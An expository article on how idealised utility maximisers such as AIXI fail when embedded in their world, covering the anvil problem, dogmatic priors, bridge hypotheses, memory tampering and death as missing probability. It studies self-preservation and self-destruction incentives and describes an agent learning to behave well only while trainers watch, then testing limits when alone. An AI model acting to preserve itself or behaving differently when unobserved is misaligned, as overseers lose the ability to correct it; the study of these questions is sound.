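# How ideal utility maximisers fail when they are part of the world they model

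## What an ideal utility maximiser is and what it leaves out

An ideal utility maximiser is a theoretical agent that uses everything it has observed to predict the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the best expected result by its own measure of better and worse. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such agents as a standard of rational choice. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing about its world, learns from what it observes and plans ahead. Its whole definition fits on one line, but nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computation.

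These models usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends actions in and gets observations back, but nothing in the world can change the process that chooses its actions. Real agents lack this protection. A robot's processor can overheat, someone can cover its camera, and a programmer or the robot itself can overwrite the memory that stores its goals. Research on embedded agency studies how the standard theory fails for agents that are physical parts of their environment, and what could replace it.

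### Histories, policies and utility

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a set-up in which an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward (a number). The history is the alternating record of actions and percepts up to some time. A policy is a rule that says which action to take after each history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

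A utility function gives each possible outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability under that action.

A utility maximiser can make a single press on a box with two buttons. Button A gives 4 units for certain. Button B gives 10 units with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. If utility is the number of units, A has an expected utility of 4 and B of about 3.33, so the maximiser chooses A. With a different utility function, it may choose differently even though the box is the same. An agent that needs 10 units to pay off a debt, and counts anything less as worthless, presses B.

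Over many steps the quantity to maximise is the value of a policy: the total reward to expect from some history onwards if the agent follows that policy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big]$$

where π is the policy, ν the environment, $h_{<t}$ the history before step t, and r the reward at each step. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between 0 and 1.

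The original AIXI maximises reward and has no separate utility function. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces the sum of rewards with an arbitrary function of the history. Reward maximisation is then the special case in which a history's utility is the sum of the rewards recorded in it. But somebody has to write the utility function beforehand, whereas a person can hand out rewards as events unfold.

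### Building AIXI

Unlike the agent at the two-button box, AIXI does not know the odds, so it needs a way to spread its belief over everything the box might do. Hutter represents each candidate environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output.

A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a 10-bit program starts with about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. This weighting is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which formalises Ockham's preference for simple explanations.

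AIXI learns by running every program on its past actions and discarding those whose output differs from the percepts it received. The remaining programs keep the same weights relative to one another.

Then comes planning. AIXI works through the tree of possible futures up to the end of its lifetime. Wherever the agent is to move it takes the best branch, and wherever the environment is to move it averages over the possible percepts, using the weights of the programs that produce them. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this into one expression:

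$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations o and rewards r of the history. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step k to the final step m. Each Σ to their left averages over the next percept, each max picks the best next action, and "arg max" means that the output is the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the maximum itself. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

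In the box example, the agent now gets two presses. To keep the arithmetic simple, it considers only two programs, whereas AIXI considers infinitely many. In a 2-bit program, A always yields 4 and B yields nothing. In a 3-bit program, A always yields 4 and B always yields 10. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which normalise to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

If the agent presses A first, it gets a reward of 4 and learns nothing, since both programs predict that reward. Its best second press is A again, for a total of 8. If it presses B first, then with probability 2/3 it gets nothing, drops the 3-bit program and presses A, for a total of 4. With probability 1/3 it gets 10, drops the 2-bit program and presses B again, for a total of 20. The average total is about 9.33, so AIXI starts with B, even though it would choose A if it had only one press.

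The interleaving of max and Σ matters here because it lets the agent see the first percept before choosing the second press. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance would do best by pressing A twice, for an expected total of 8, which is 1.33 less. No separate preference for exploration is needed, because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, actions that reduce uncertainty already count as high-reward actions through what they allow later.

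AIXI is "ideal" in a rather narrow sense. According to *From AGI to ASI*, no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior, although some other agent may do better in any particular environment. Hutter also pointed to AIXI's Pareto optimality, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, and that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI's optimality is therefore relative to its prior, even before anyone puts the agent inside its world.

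### On-policy and off-policy histories

In the two-press example AIXI's policy is: press B, then press B again if it paid and A if it did not. A history that begins with B is on-policy. A history that begins with A is off-policy, because it contains an action that the agent would not itself have chosen. (In reinforcement learning more broadly, the same words distinguish learning the value of the policy one follows from learning the value of some other policy.)

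Suppose a short circuit presses A on the first turn, so the agent receives 4 and has one press left. Maximising expected reward from the start does not determine what the agent should do next, because its policy never leads to that history and the starting value is 9.33 whatever the policy prescribes there. Leike's definition resolves this by calling a policy optimal only if it achieves the best possible value after every history, including those it would never produce. Under that definition the agent chooses A, because its probabilities are still 2/3 and 1/3 and only one press remains.

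The short circuit itself does not change the agent's beliefs. The formula treats actions as inputs to the programs, which do not predict them, so a press that the agent never chose is not evidence for or against any hypothesis. This is harmless for an agent outside its world, because its chosen actions always go through and it never enters an off-policy history. Once something in the world can interfere with the agent's output, how the definition handles such histories matters a great deal.

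AIXI can remain wrong about actions it never takes. Leike describes a general result that, under suitable conditions, an agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but the result does not cover actions outside that policy. If the program in which B pays 10 is 6 bits long instead of 3, its probability drops to 1/17, and with ten presses or fewer, trying B is no longer worth the expected loss. The agent presses A every time, correctly predicts a payment of 4, and never finds out whether B pays 10. With eleven presses, trying B is worthwhile, but a longer life does not solve the problem in general. Kim and Lee cite a theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee in every environment that its value will eventually stay less than 0.25 below the best achievable value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

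### Alexei and Emmy

People who work on AIXI often compare it to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI responds to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

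Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. To him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to pictures on a screen, and he wins by finding the presses that lead to the best pictures. He can hold in his head a fully detailed model of every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is outside the game and the game cannot alter it.

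Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is itself part of that world, so she has no function to feed inputs into, and it is unclear what it means to compare the action she takes with actions that never happen. She is smaller than the world and cannot store a full model of it, let alone of every world it might be. She can change herself, for better or worse. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so she can be broken just as a rock or a computer can.

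Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use "decoupled" to mean much the same as "dualistic". They propose instead an agent with beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

For many purposes dualism is the right simplification. Hutter describes a computable approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Nothing in Pac-Man can affect the computer that runs the player, so the model could safely leave that computer out. If the same mathematics controlled a robot, the model would leave out the robot, even though its surroundings can affect it.

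### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every computable environment, but none of them contains AIXI, because no program can compute what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable.

Suppose some program did compute AIXI's action after every history. Then a slightly longer program, the adversary, could use it as a subroutine to work against AIXI. The adversary gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first departure onwards. The adversary is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive prior weight w, perhaps 2 to the power −100.

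In this environment, AIXI by definition does what AIXI would do, so it earns 0 at every step. Its estimates of its own policy's value converge to the truth on-policy, so the value it expects approaches 0 and eventually falls below w. But every percept has matched the adversary's predictions, so AIXI has never ruled the adversary out and still gives it a probability of at least w. If that hypothesis is true, any departure from AIXI's policy would earn the maximum reward from then on, so the expected value of departing is at least w. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, so the value it expects cannot be below w. This is a contradiction, so the program that was supposed to compute AIXI cannot exist.

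It follows that no program could compute a world in which AIXI sits in a box on a table, moving levers that a camera can see. Hutter's full definition admits somewhat more than computable environments (it includes those that a program can approximate from below), but Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI is harder to compute than these too. The guarantees for a Bayesian learner usually require the true environment to be in its hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some probability. AIXI's class is broad enough to meet this requirement for almost any world except one that contains AIXI.

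This problem may remain in practice. Any AIXI that someone builds will be a computable approximation. AIXI's hypotheses can contain an ordinary program like this, but the approximation has to use its own hypotheses, which are fewer. To simulate itself accurately, it would also have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, and Heinisch doubts that this is feasible.

The same difficulty turns up in very small cases. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to that belief is a policy of the same form, so the players can model each other. But if the class of policies they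 consider also includes "cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move", it no longer contains the best reply. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it models. They construct a class that avoids this problem by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. This requires further assumptions. With several players, all of them must use the same oracle, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes as hard to justify.

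### The parts of an agent that its world can contain

Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI. Cameras and microphones supply its observations, its actions drive the limbs and a loudspeaker, and its reward depends partly on its battery and the condition of its body and partly on a teacher. Such a robot could physically reach all the things that the formula treats as outside the world.

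The agent's processor is an object in the room, and a dualistic agent may see nothing wrong with dropping an anvil on it. Its sensors are objects too, and an agent that cares about what its camera reports can hold a picture in front of the lens. If the agent has a utility function, its goals are stored as data that an accident, a programmer or the robot's own arm can change. Its reasoning is a physical process that it may need to reason about, for instance when it predicts what it will choose tomorrow or decides whether to trust a successor it has designed. It can also have preferences about its own preferences, like a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. The utility function then has to assign a number to facts about itself.

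## The anvil: an agent that cannot represent its own hardware

The best-known objection to AIXI as a design for a physical machine began as a blog comment. In 2008, a reader commented on the *Overcoming Bias* post "Qualitatively Confused" that with enough computing time one could build a working AI out of AIXItl. This is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the programs it considers to length l and running time t. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who had written the post, replied that both AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own ...".

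Yudkowsky's comment combines three claims. The first is that AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. The second is that it will eventually try the anvil, to test some hypothesis that predicts a reward for doing so. The third is that the mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost. Only the first follows from AIXI's definition.

### What the formula leaves out

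Each max in AIXI's formula stands for a choice that AIXI will make. The formula applies a max after every possible history, including those in which an anvil has landed on the computer. No output from the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses can change this. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which the anvil falls and something other than this calculation picks its later actions, so no amount of data can lead it to that conclusion.

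AIXI can represent what the anvil does to its percepts. One of its programs prints a normal view of the workshop until the anvil falls, and from then on a black image and a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. If AIXI gives that program most of its weight, it will avoid the anvil as firmly as an agent that understands death. Hutter's full definition also admits programs that stop printing percepts, which amounts to an implicit probability of death. Yudkowsky was right that AIXI cannot represent the anvil as the end of its own reasoning, but this does not mean that AIXI will drop it.

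The formula does not assume that losses are recoverable either. In the game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. AIXI plans ahead, so it can play Sokoban well if the programs it weights more heavily predict that boxes can get stuck.

Some theorems about how well such agents learn assume that mistakes are recoverable. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a far-sighted Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible in ergodic Markov decision processes. Roughly, these are worlds in which the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. The result does not extend to all computable environments, since many of them contain traps. AIXI therefore has no such guarantee in a world with anvils, though this does not mean that it cannot recognise the danger.

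### Three hypotheses about a rope

A robot sorts screws for a reward of 0.5 per step. An anvil hangs over its computer on a rope that the robot can cut. The robot considers only three programs, which keeps the arithmetic short. The programs make identical predictions while the rope is intact but predict different rewards after it is cut. The table lists two slightly different sets of program lengths.

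| What follows the cut | Reward per step | Prior 1 | Prior 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.5 | 10 bits, probability 8/11 | 10 bits, probability 8/11 |
| Reward stops for good | 0 | 12 bits, probability 2/11 | 13 bits, probability 1/11 |
| Reward rises to the maximum | 1 | 13 bits, probability 1/11 | 12 bits, probability 2/11 |
| Expected value of cutting | | 5/11, about 0.45 | 6/11, about 0.55 |

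Sorting screws for ever is worth 0.5. The robot leaves the rope alone under Prior 1 and cuts it under Prior 2. The priors differ only by one bit in the length of two programs, and program lengths depend on the programming language the designer happened to choose.

The harmless hypothesis cancels out of the comparison. If the robot's present reward is r, it cuts the rope when

$$p_{\text{rise}}\,(1-r) \;>\; p_{\text{stop}}\,r$$

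where the two p's are the probabilities that reward rises and that it stops. At r = 0.9, a rise has to be more than nine times as probable as a stop before the robot gambles. At r = 0.1, one ninth as probable is enough. A well-paid robot is cautious, and a badly paid one has little to lose.

Even a million steps of sorting would not shift these odds, because all three programs predict the same percepts during that work. If the robot cuts the rope, the anvil destroys its computer, so the robot receives no further percepts and never learns that it was wrong. In the two-button example, by contrast, a disappointing press eliminated a program, and the agent could use that knowledge on its next press. If the builders start a second robot with the same prior and an empty history, it will cut the rope too.

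### Priors that dictate behaviour

Real AIXI has infinitely many programs. Leike and Hutter proved that whether their errors average out to something sensible depends on the prior.

Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "never touch the rope", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all AIXI's hypotheses. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the environment switches to what they call hell, a reward of 0 for ever. Then they combine the two into a new mixture,

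$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives every environment in AIXI's class some probability, so it counts as universal. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to the same percepts. No evidence can separate them, and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) for good.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell. Even if the remaining 1% of cases went perfectly, departing would be worth slightly less than 0.01. So the agent follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if some untried action would earn the maximum reward of 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

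The proof works for every computable policy. It covers "never touch the rope", which would be a useful dogma for the robot, but also "cut the rope on the first morning". For a small enough ε, there is a universal prior under which cutting the rope that morning is the only optimal action.

Such priors are hard to exclude on principle. One natural test is whether the universal machine behind the prior and an ordinary one can simulate each other using short translation programs. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it is also short if all three are simple. Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but report that the one serious attempt to define a natural machine failed.

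Another prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime, makes all policies equally good. In effect, a hidden coin toss before every step determines whether the agent's two actions are swapped, so nothing the agent does affects its expected reward. Cutting the rope and leaving it alone then have the same value, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which one the agent chooses.

Leike and Hutter chose these priors to be perverse, so the results do not show that a typical AIXI would cut the rope. But they imply that AIXI's definition alone is not enough to predict whether it will destroy itself, and that any such prediction must also draw on something about the prior or the agent's experience.

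Extra exploration would weaken a dogmatic belief, but it is poor protection against anvils. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds exploration to Bayesian planning, and its average performance approaches the best achievable in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that it does this by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, such as letting an anvil crush it, because the best reward it can then achieve is low and easy to get.

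### Training the agent to keep away

If the prior does not protect the robot, its builders might be able to do so through training. One early answer to Yudkowsky was to let AIXItl learn physics during a careful training period, before it gets full use of its arms and access to its own hardware. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) examines this idea in a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests reducing AIXI's reward a little when it starts to lift the anvil, so that it learns to avoid anvils without needing a concept of death.

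Bensinger objects that trainers can only punish AIXI for taking risks they recognise. AIXI learns to predict the trainers, so if it expects them to overlook some exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to be careful.

He also doubts that small punishments near a cliff would deter an agent that suspects a huge reward at the bottom. The expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn. In the rope example, training has to convince the agent that "reward stops for good" is more probable than "reward rises to the maximum". Mild punishments for approaching the rope may do little to achieve this, because they are mainly evidence about approaching it.

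AIXI would also notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button. Once alone, it would do what a good Bayesian does and test whether going near the edge of the cliff still brings punishment, and it would find that it doesn't.

These objections apply to punishment used as a substitute for understanding. They apply less to a training period in which the robot watches anvils flatten cameras, radios and other robots, because that gives it evidence about anvils rather than about trainers. It still might not infer that an anvil would destroy its own computer.

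### Learning which machine matters

AIXI could learn a lot about its computer through ordinary experiments. Suppose it finds a machine on a table, flips a bit in it and sees a flash of blue. It then loosens a cable, and half its view goes dark. The programs consistent with these observations are ones in which its percepts depend on that machine. AIXI can then predict that crushing the machine would drastically change its percepts, and probably its rewards.

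Commenters on Bensinger's dialogue proposed stronger versions. One imagined an AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share data. Each time a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that place, and after a few losses it could extrapolate to losing the last machine. A sceptic doubted that AIXI could learn about death by watching the destruction of an identical twin, because AIXI's own input would continue and the twin's destruction would be just another observation. In reply, another commenter proposed putting several AIXItl agents in a room, letting them read one another's percepts, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would receive garbage from the crushed agent and might conclude that anvils are bad for machines like themselves.

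Bensinger accepts that AIXI could study its computer and even improve it, but he thinks AIXI would treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would never expect damage to it to end its own stream of percepts. The commenter who raised the case replied that AIXI would still expect its actions to stop affecting its percepts, and that this is reason enough to be careful. The commenter seems to be right about outright destruction, because a reward maximiser can have a strong motive to protect a tool that all its future reward depends on.

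AIXI's predictions then depend largely on which programs are shorter. Bensinger argues that a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then carries on in the same way will always be shorter than one with a special ending. He compares AIXI's situation to a morning when your toaster keeps burning you in unlikely ways. You would hardly conclude from this that the universe will cease to exist the next time you make toast.

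One critic had the opposite intuition, that a program simulating the room would need extra code to exempt one computer, because its physics already includes anvils crushing things. Another commenter objected that every hypothesis has to single out that computer anyway, because it has to find AIXI's percepts somewhere in the simulated world.

Suppose a program simulates the workshop and obtains AIXI's percepts by reading voltages at certain points in the computer. After the anvil falls, the program keeps reading those points, which are now wreckage at 0 volts. If 0 volts means a reward of 0, AIXI expects a reward of 0 for ever and avoids the anvil. If the engineers wired the reward signal the other way round, so that 0 volts means the maximum reward, the same simulation leads AIXI to expect the maximum reward for ever. The hypothesis in which reward rises after the anvil falls could therefore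 be a program that simulates everything in the room correctly and is wrong only about what counts as a percept.

According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later formal treatment of the problem, a hypothesis becomes considerably longer when it includes rules for translating between physical states and an agent's observations. One possible reply is that the extra length causes a learner of Solomonoff's type to make only a limited number of wrong predictions before it catches up. That is reassuring for most purposes, but less so for a robot with a rope, because a single mistake can be fatal and the limit doesn't control which mistakes the robot makes.

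### Bridge hypotheses

In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) traces the problem to the basic model in which an agent and an environment exchange symbols. He pictures the agent, Alice, and the environment, Everett, as two computers that each print bits onto the other's input tape. Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always prints 0, always prints 1, copies her last bit, or prints its opposite. She prints 1 and receives 1, which leaves "always 1" and "copies", each with probability 1/2. If Alice likes receiving 1s, she will print 1 forever.

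Alice reasons flawlessly, but all her hypotheses are about which bit comes next. Everett could also edit her memory or crush her, and she could not represent either event as happening to her, even if she had a richer set of hypotheses about bits.

In Bensinger's view, such an agent lacks bridge hypotheses, which are rules that link its experiences to physical states of the world it believes in. AIXI has only one such rule, which identifies its percepts with the symbols that a program prints, and no evidence can lead AIXI to revise it. A better agent would weigh many candidate rules against the evidence. The essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces the wider problem of how to build a reasoner that can treat its own computations as processes in the world, and calls it "naturalized induction".

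Bensinger's example is Cai, an agent that lives in a grid of tiles and sees cyan, magenta and yellow. One bridge hypothesis might be that Cai sees cyan when the tile on its left is in a certain state, and a rival might link cyan to the tile on its right. Cai can test these by changing one tile at a time and seeing which change affects its experience, much as AIXI could with the machine on the table. Unlike AIXI, Cai has some bridge hypotheses that include the case in which an anvil crushes the sensor and there are no experiences, so it does not have to predict what it will see afterwards.

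Cai also cares about grey tiles rather than percepts, and wants as many of them as possible. If it learns that its actions depend on a sensor, a motor and the part of its brain that stores its goal, it can work out that damage to any of them will probably mean fewer grey tiles. It then protects all three for the sake of the tiles, without being trained against each danger separately. Bensinger changes both the agent's hypotheses and the object of its preferences, and some of Cai's sensible behaviour comes from the second change.

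Nobody has yet turned bridge hypotheses into an algorithm, and Bensinger describes even a formal account of how they should work as an open problem. In the dialogue, Xia complains that "Let's be more naturalistic" is a slogan, and that the alternative may have flaws worse than AIXI's that nobody can see yet because the proposal is so informal. Bensinger concedes that the worry is reasonable, though it would not make AIXI any less flawed.

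### Ordinary traps and damage to the agent

Any learner can be killed by something it has not encountered before. One of Bensinger's critics remarked that his own children would already have maimed or killed themselves without parental supervision. Another commenter, V_V, wrote under Bensinger's essay that the anvil argument mixes up two problems. The first is how to learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Reinforcement learning researchers have long known about this problem, and V_V doubts that it has a general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. The second is how to make decisions when an action may modify the agent.

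Bensinger answers that it matters why an agent drops the anvil. A newborn may do it out of ignorance, which more information would have prevented, while AIXI may do it because of a bias in its prior that could remain however much it learns. He argues that nobody can eliminate ignorance, but it may be possible to remove a bias.

This suggests testing whether the agent still makes the mistake when it is told exactly how its percepts depend on its actions. In an ordinary trap it does not, because an agent that knows reward stops for good after the cut will not cut the rope. The anvil is also an ordinary trap by this test if it destroys the computer completely.

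Memory loss is a harder case. A robot has learned which of ten drawers holds its battery. It opens one drawer a day, and the right one earns it 4 units of reward. A technician offers it 6 units, once, to spend a day having its memory wiped. AIXI's formula counts this as a gain of 2 units, because every later max still uses the full history, including the location of the battery. The real robot wakes up with no memory and opens, on average, 4.5 empty drawers before it finds the battery again. It loses 18 units of reward during the search, so accepting the offer leaves it 16 units worse off. It cannot learn from the mistake, because the wipe also removed the record of the offer. Bensinger makes the same point about training, where punishing an agent for tampering with its memory achieves little if the tampering makes it forget the punishment.

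V_V replied that some of AIXI's programs come close to describing such cases, because in them the agent's outputs have no effect after a certain action and a subroutine controls its body instead. For the drawers, a subroutine that tries them in order would be enough, and an AIXI that gave enough weight to a program with this subroutine would turn the technician down. But in general, the robot that wakes up after the wipe is another AIXI with a shorter memory, and no program can compute what AIXI does. V_V acknowledged that the subroutine could therefore only be a mixture of computable approximations, but was not sure that this is a severe problem.

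If this is right, the anvil is a surprisingly mild example of the problem named after it, because AIXI can easily predict that it will receive no reward from now on. AIXI's hypothesis class is inadequate when the damage leaves a working agent with different memories or goals, because it would have to predict that agent's choices and cannot.

Replying to Yudkowsky's comment many years later, Cole Wyeth wrote that he had never seen a very rigorous argument for the anvil problem. We cannot assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that does not prove it would destroy itself. An approximation of AIXI might conclude that its hardware runs a program that pursues the same reward, and so defend the hardware. Wyeth has also proposed a modified AIXI for cases where something interferes with its actions. He reports that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice.

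In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth adds that people were dualists for thousands of years and survived, presumably because evolution had patched the problem with mechanisms such as pain. This is some evidence that an agent can survive with a false picture of itself. But pain is the kind of patch Xia recommends and has the same weakness, since it keeps people from putting their hands in a fire but doesn't protect them from carbon monoxide.

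## Death as missing probability: when AIXI avoids it and when it seeks it

Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses stop printing percepts at some point, for example by halting or entering an endless loop. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will go on producing output, so AIXI has to include these programs too. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1.

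A probability assignment with this kind of gap is a semimeasure, and the size of the gap is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next. Suppose a robot is watching a lamp. Programs with 60% of the weight predict that the lamp will turn green, programs with 30% predict red, and the remaining 10% print nothing more. The semimeasure loss is then 0.1.

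Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The two stop together because a policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept. The definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly that missing probability at each step.

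### Why missing probability counts as a reward of 0

To value an action, the agent takes each percept that might follow, adds its reward to the value of what comes after, multiplies by the percept's probability, and sums the results. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum.

Suppose the robot's next step brings a reward of 0.6 with probability 0.9, and no percept with probability 0.1. If it survives, it expects 5 more units of reward. Without discounting, the step is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 5) = 5.04.

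Martin and colleagues then build a second environment by adding a death percept with a reward of 0 and giving it the missing probability of 0.1. Once this percept appears, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The value is 0.9 × (0.6 + 5) + 0.1 × (0 + 0 + …) = 5.04, as before. The same replacement works at every later step, so each policy has the same value in both environments, and a value maximiser behaves identically in them. The agent therefore acts as if death were a permanent state with reward 0, even though nobody specified that reward in its design.

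How AIXI values death depends on how its definition of value handles rewards that come before the end. Hutter's one-line formula adds up complete histories that run to the final step, so a program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it has already printed. Leike and Hutter say that this older, "iterative" definition "conditions on surviving forever". In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward ε and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. An agent using the iterative definition chooses ε, while one using the newer "recursive" definition, which counts each reward as it arrives, chooses 1. Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition.

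### What happens when every reward drops by 1

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows its true environment, so the results don't depend on a prior. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. Suppose rewards are bounded and the agent can take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, which has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take that action, because some other action is worth more. If rewards are always negative, it will take a fatal action, because every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

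A robot can take ten more safe steps, each with a reward of 0.6. Living is therefore worth 6 and death is worth 0, so the robot chooses to live. Its engineers then subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Each step now has a reward of −0.4, which makes living worth −4. Death is still worth 0, so the robot chooses death.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which option is best, because when every history has the same length, the value of each option falls equally. Leike and Hutter therefore allow such rescaling when the environment is a proper probability measure, with no missing probability. With a semimeasure, the shift lowers an option's value by 1 for every step the agent expects to survive, so it penalises longer lives more. The engineers could prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward too.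 Ten steps of death would then be worth −10, and the robot would prefer living, which is worth −4.

Shifting rewards upward can also change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot can take a second job that gives a reward of 0.9 per step but carries a 5% risk of death at each step. Over ten steps, this job has an expected total reward of about 6.9, against 6 for the safe one, so the robot takes the dangerous job. If the engineers add 1 to every reward, the totals become about 14.5 for the dangerous job and 16 for the safe one, so the robot chooses the safe job. Non-negative rewards therefore rule out choosing certain death, but they don't rule out risking death when the reward is high enough.

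Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The device also depends on the agent expecting its percepts to end when its hardware is destroyed. If it expects to see a black image and receive a reward of −1 for ever, it will protect the hardware.

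A more recent paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), uses a low minimum reward to make an AIXI-like agent cautious. The minimum is −L, far below what the agent normally receives, and the agent can never rule out that an event it has not yet seen will bring −L from then on. It can defer to a mentor, and needs to do so for safety on only a limited number of steps. Combining such a minimum with a semimeasure requires care, because the agent would prefer an ending worth 0 to receiving −L.

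### Why survivors grow surer of survival

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. But the only evidence for a deadly environment would be its own death, which it cannot learn from.

Suppose a robot gives equal probability to two environments that look the same. One is safe, and the other kills it with probability 10% at each step. Surviving 20 steps has probability 1 in the safe environment and 0.9^20, or about 0.12, in the risky one. If the robot survives that long, the probability it assigns to being in the risky environment falls from 50% to 0.12/1.12, or about 11%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% to about 1.1%, although the risk is still 10% if it is in the risky environment.

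The robot's arithmetic is correct. If 1,000 of these robots start in each environment, then after 20 steps all 1,000 are alive in the safe one and about 122 in the risky one, so 11% of the survivors are in danger. About 12 of those 122 will die at the next step, though each of them estimates its chance of dying at roughly one in a hundred.

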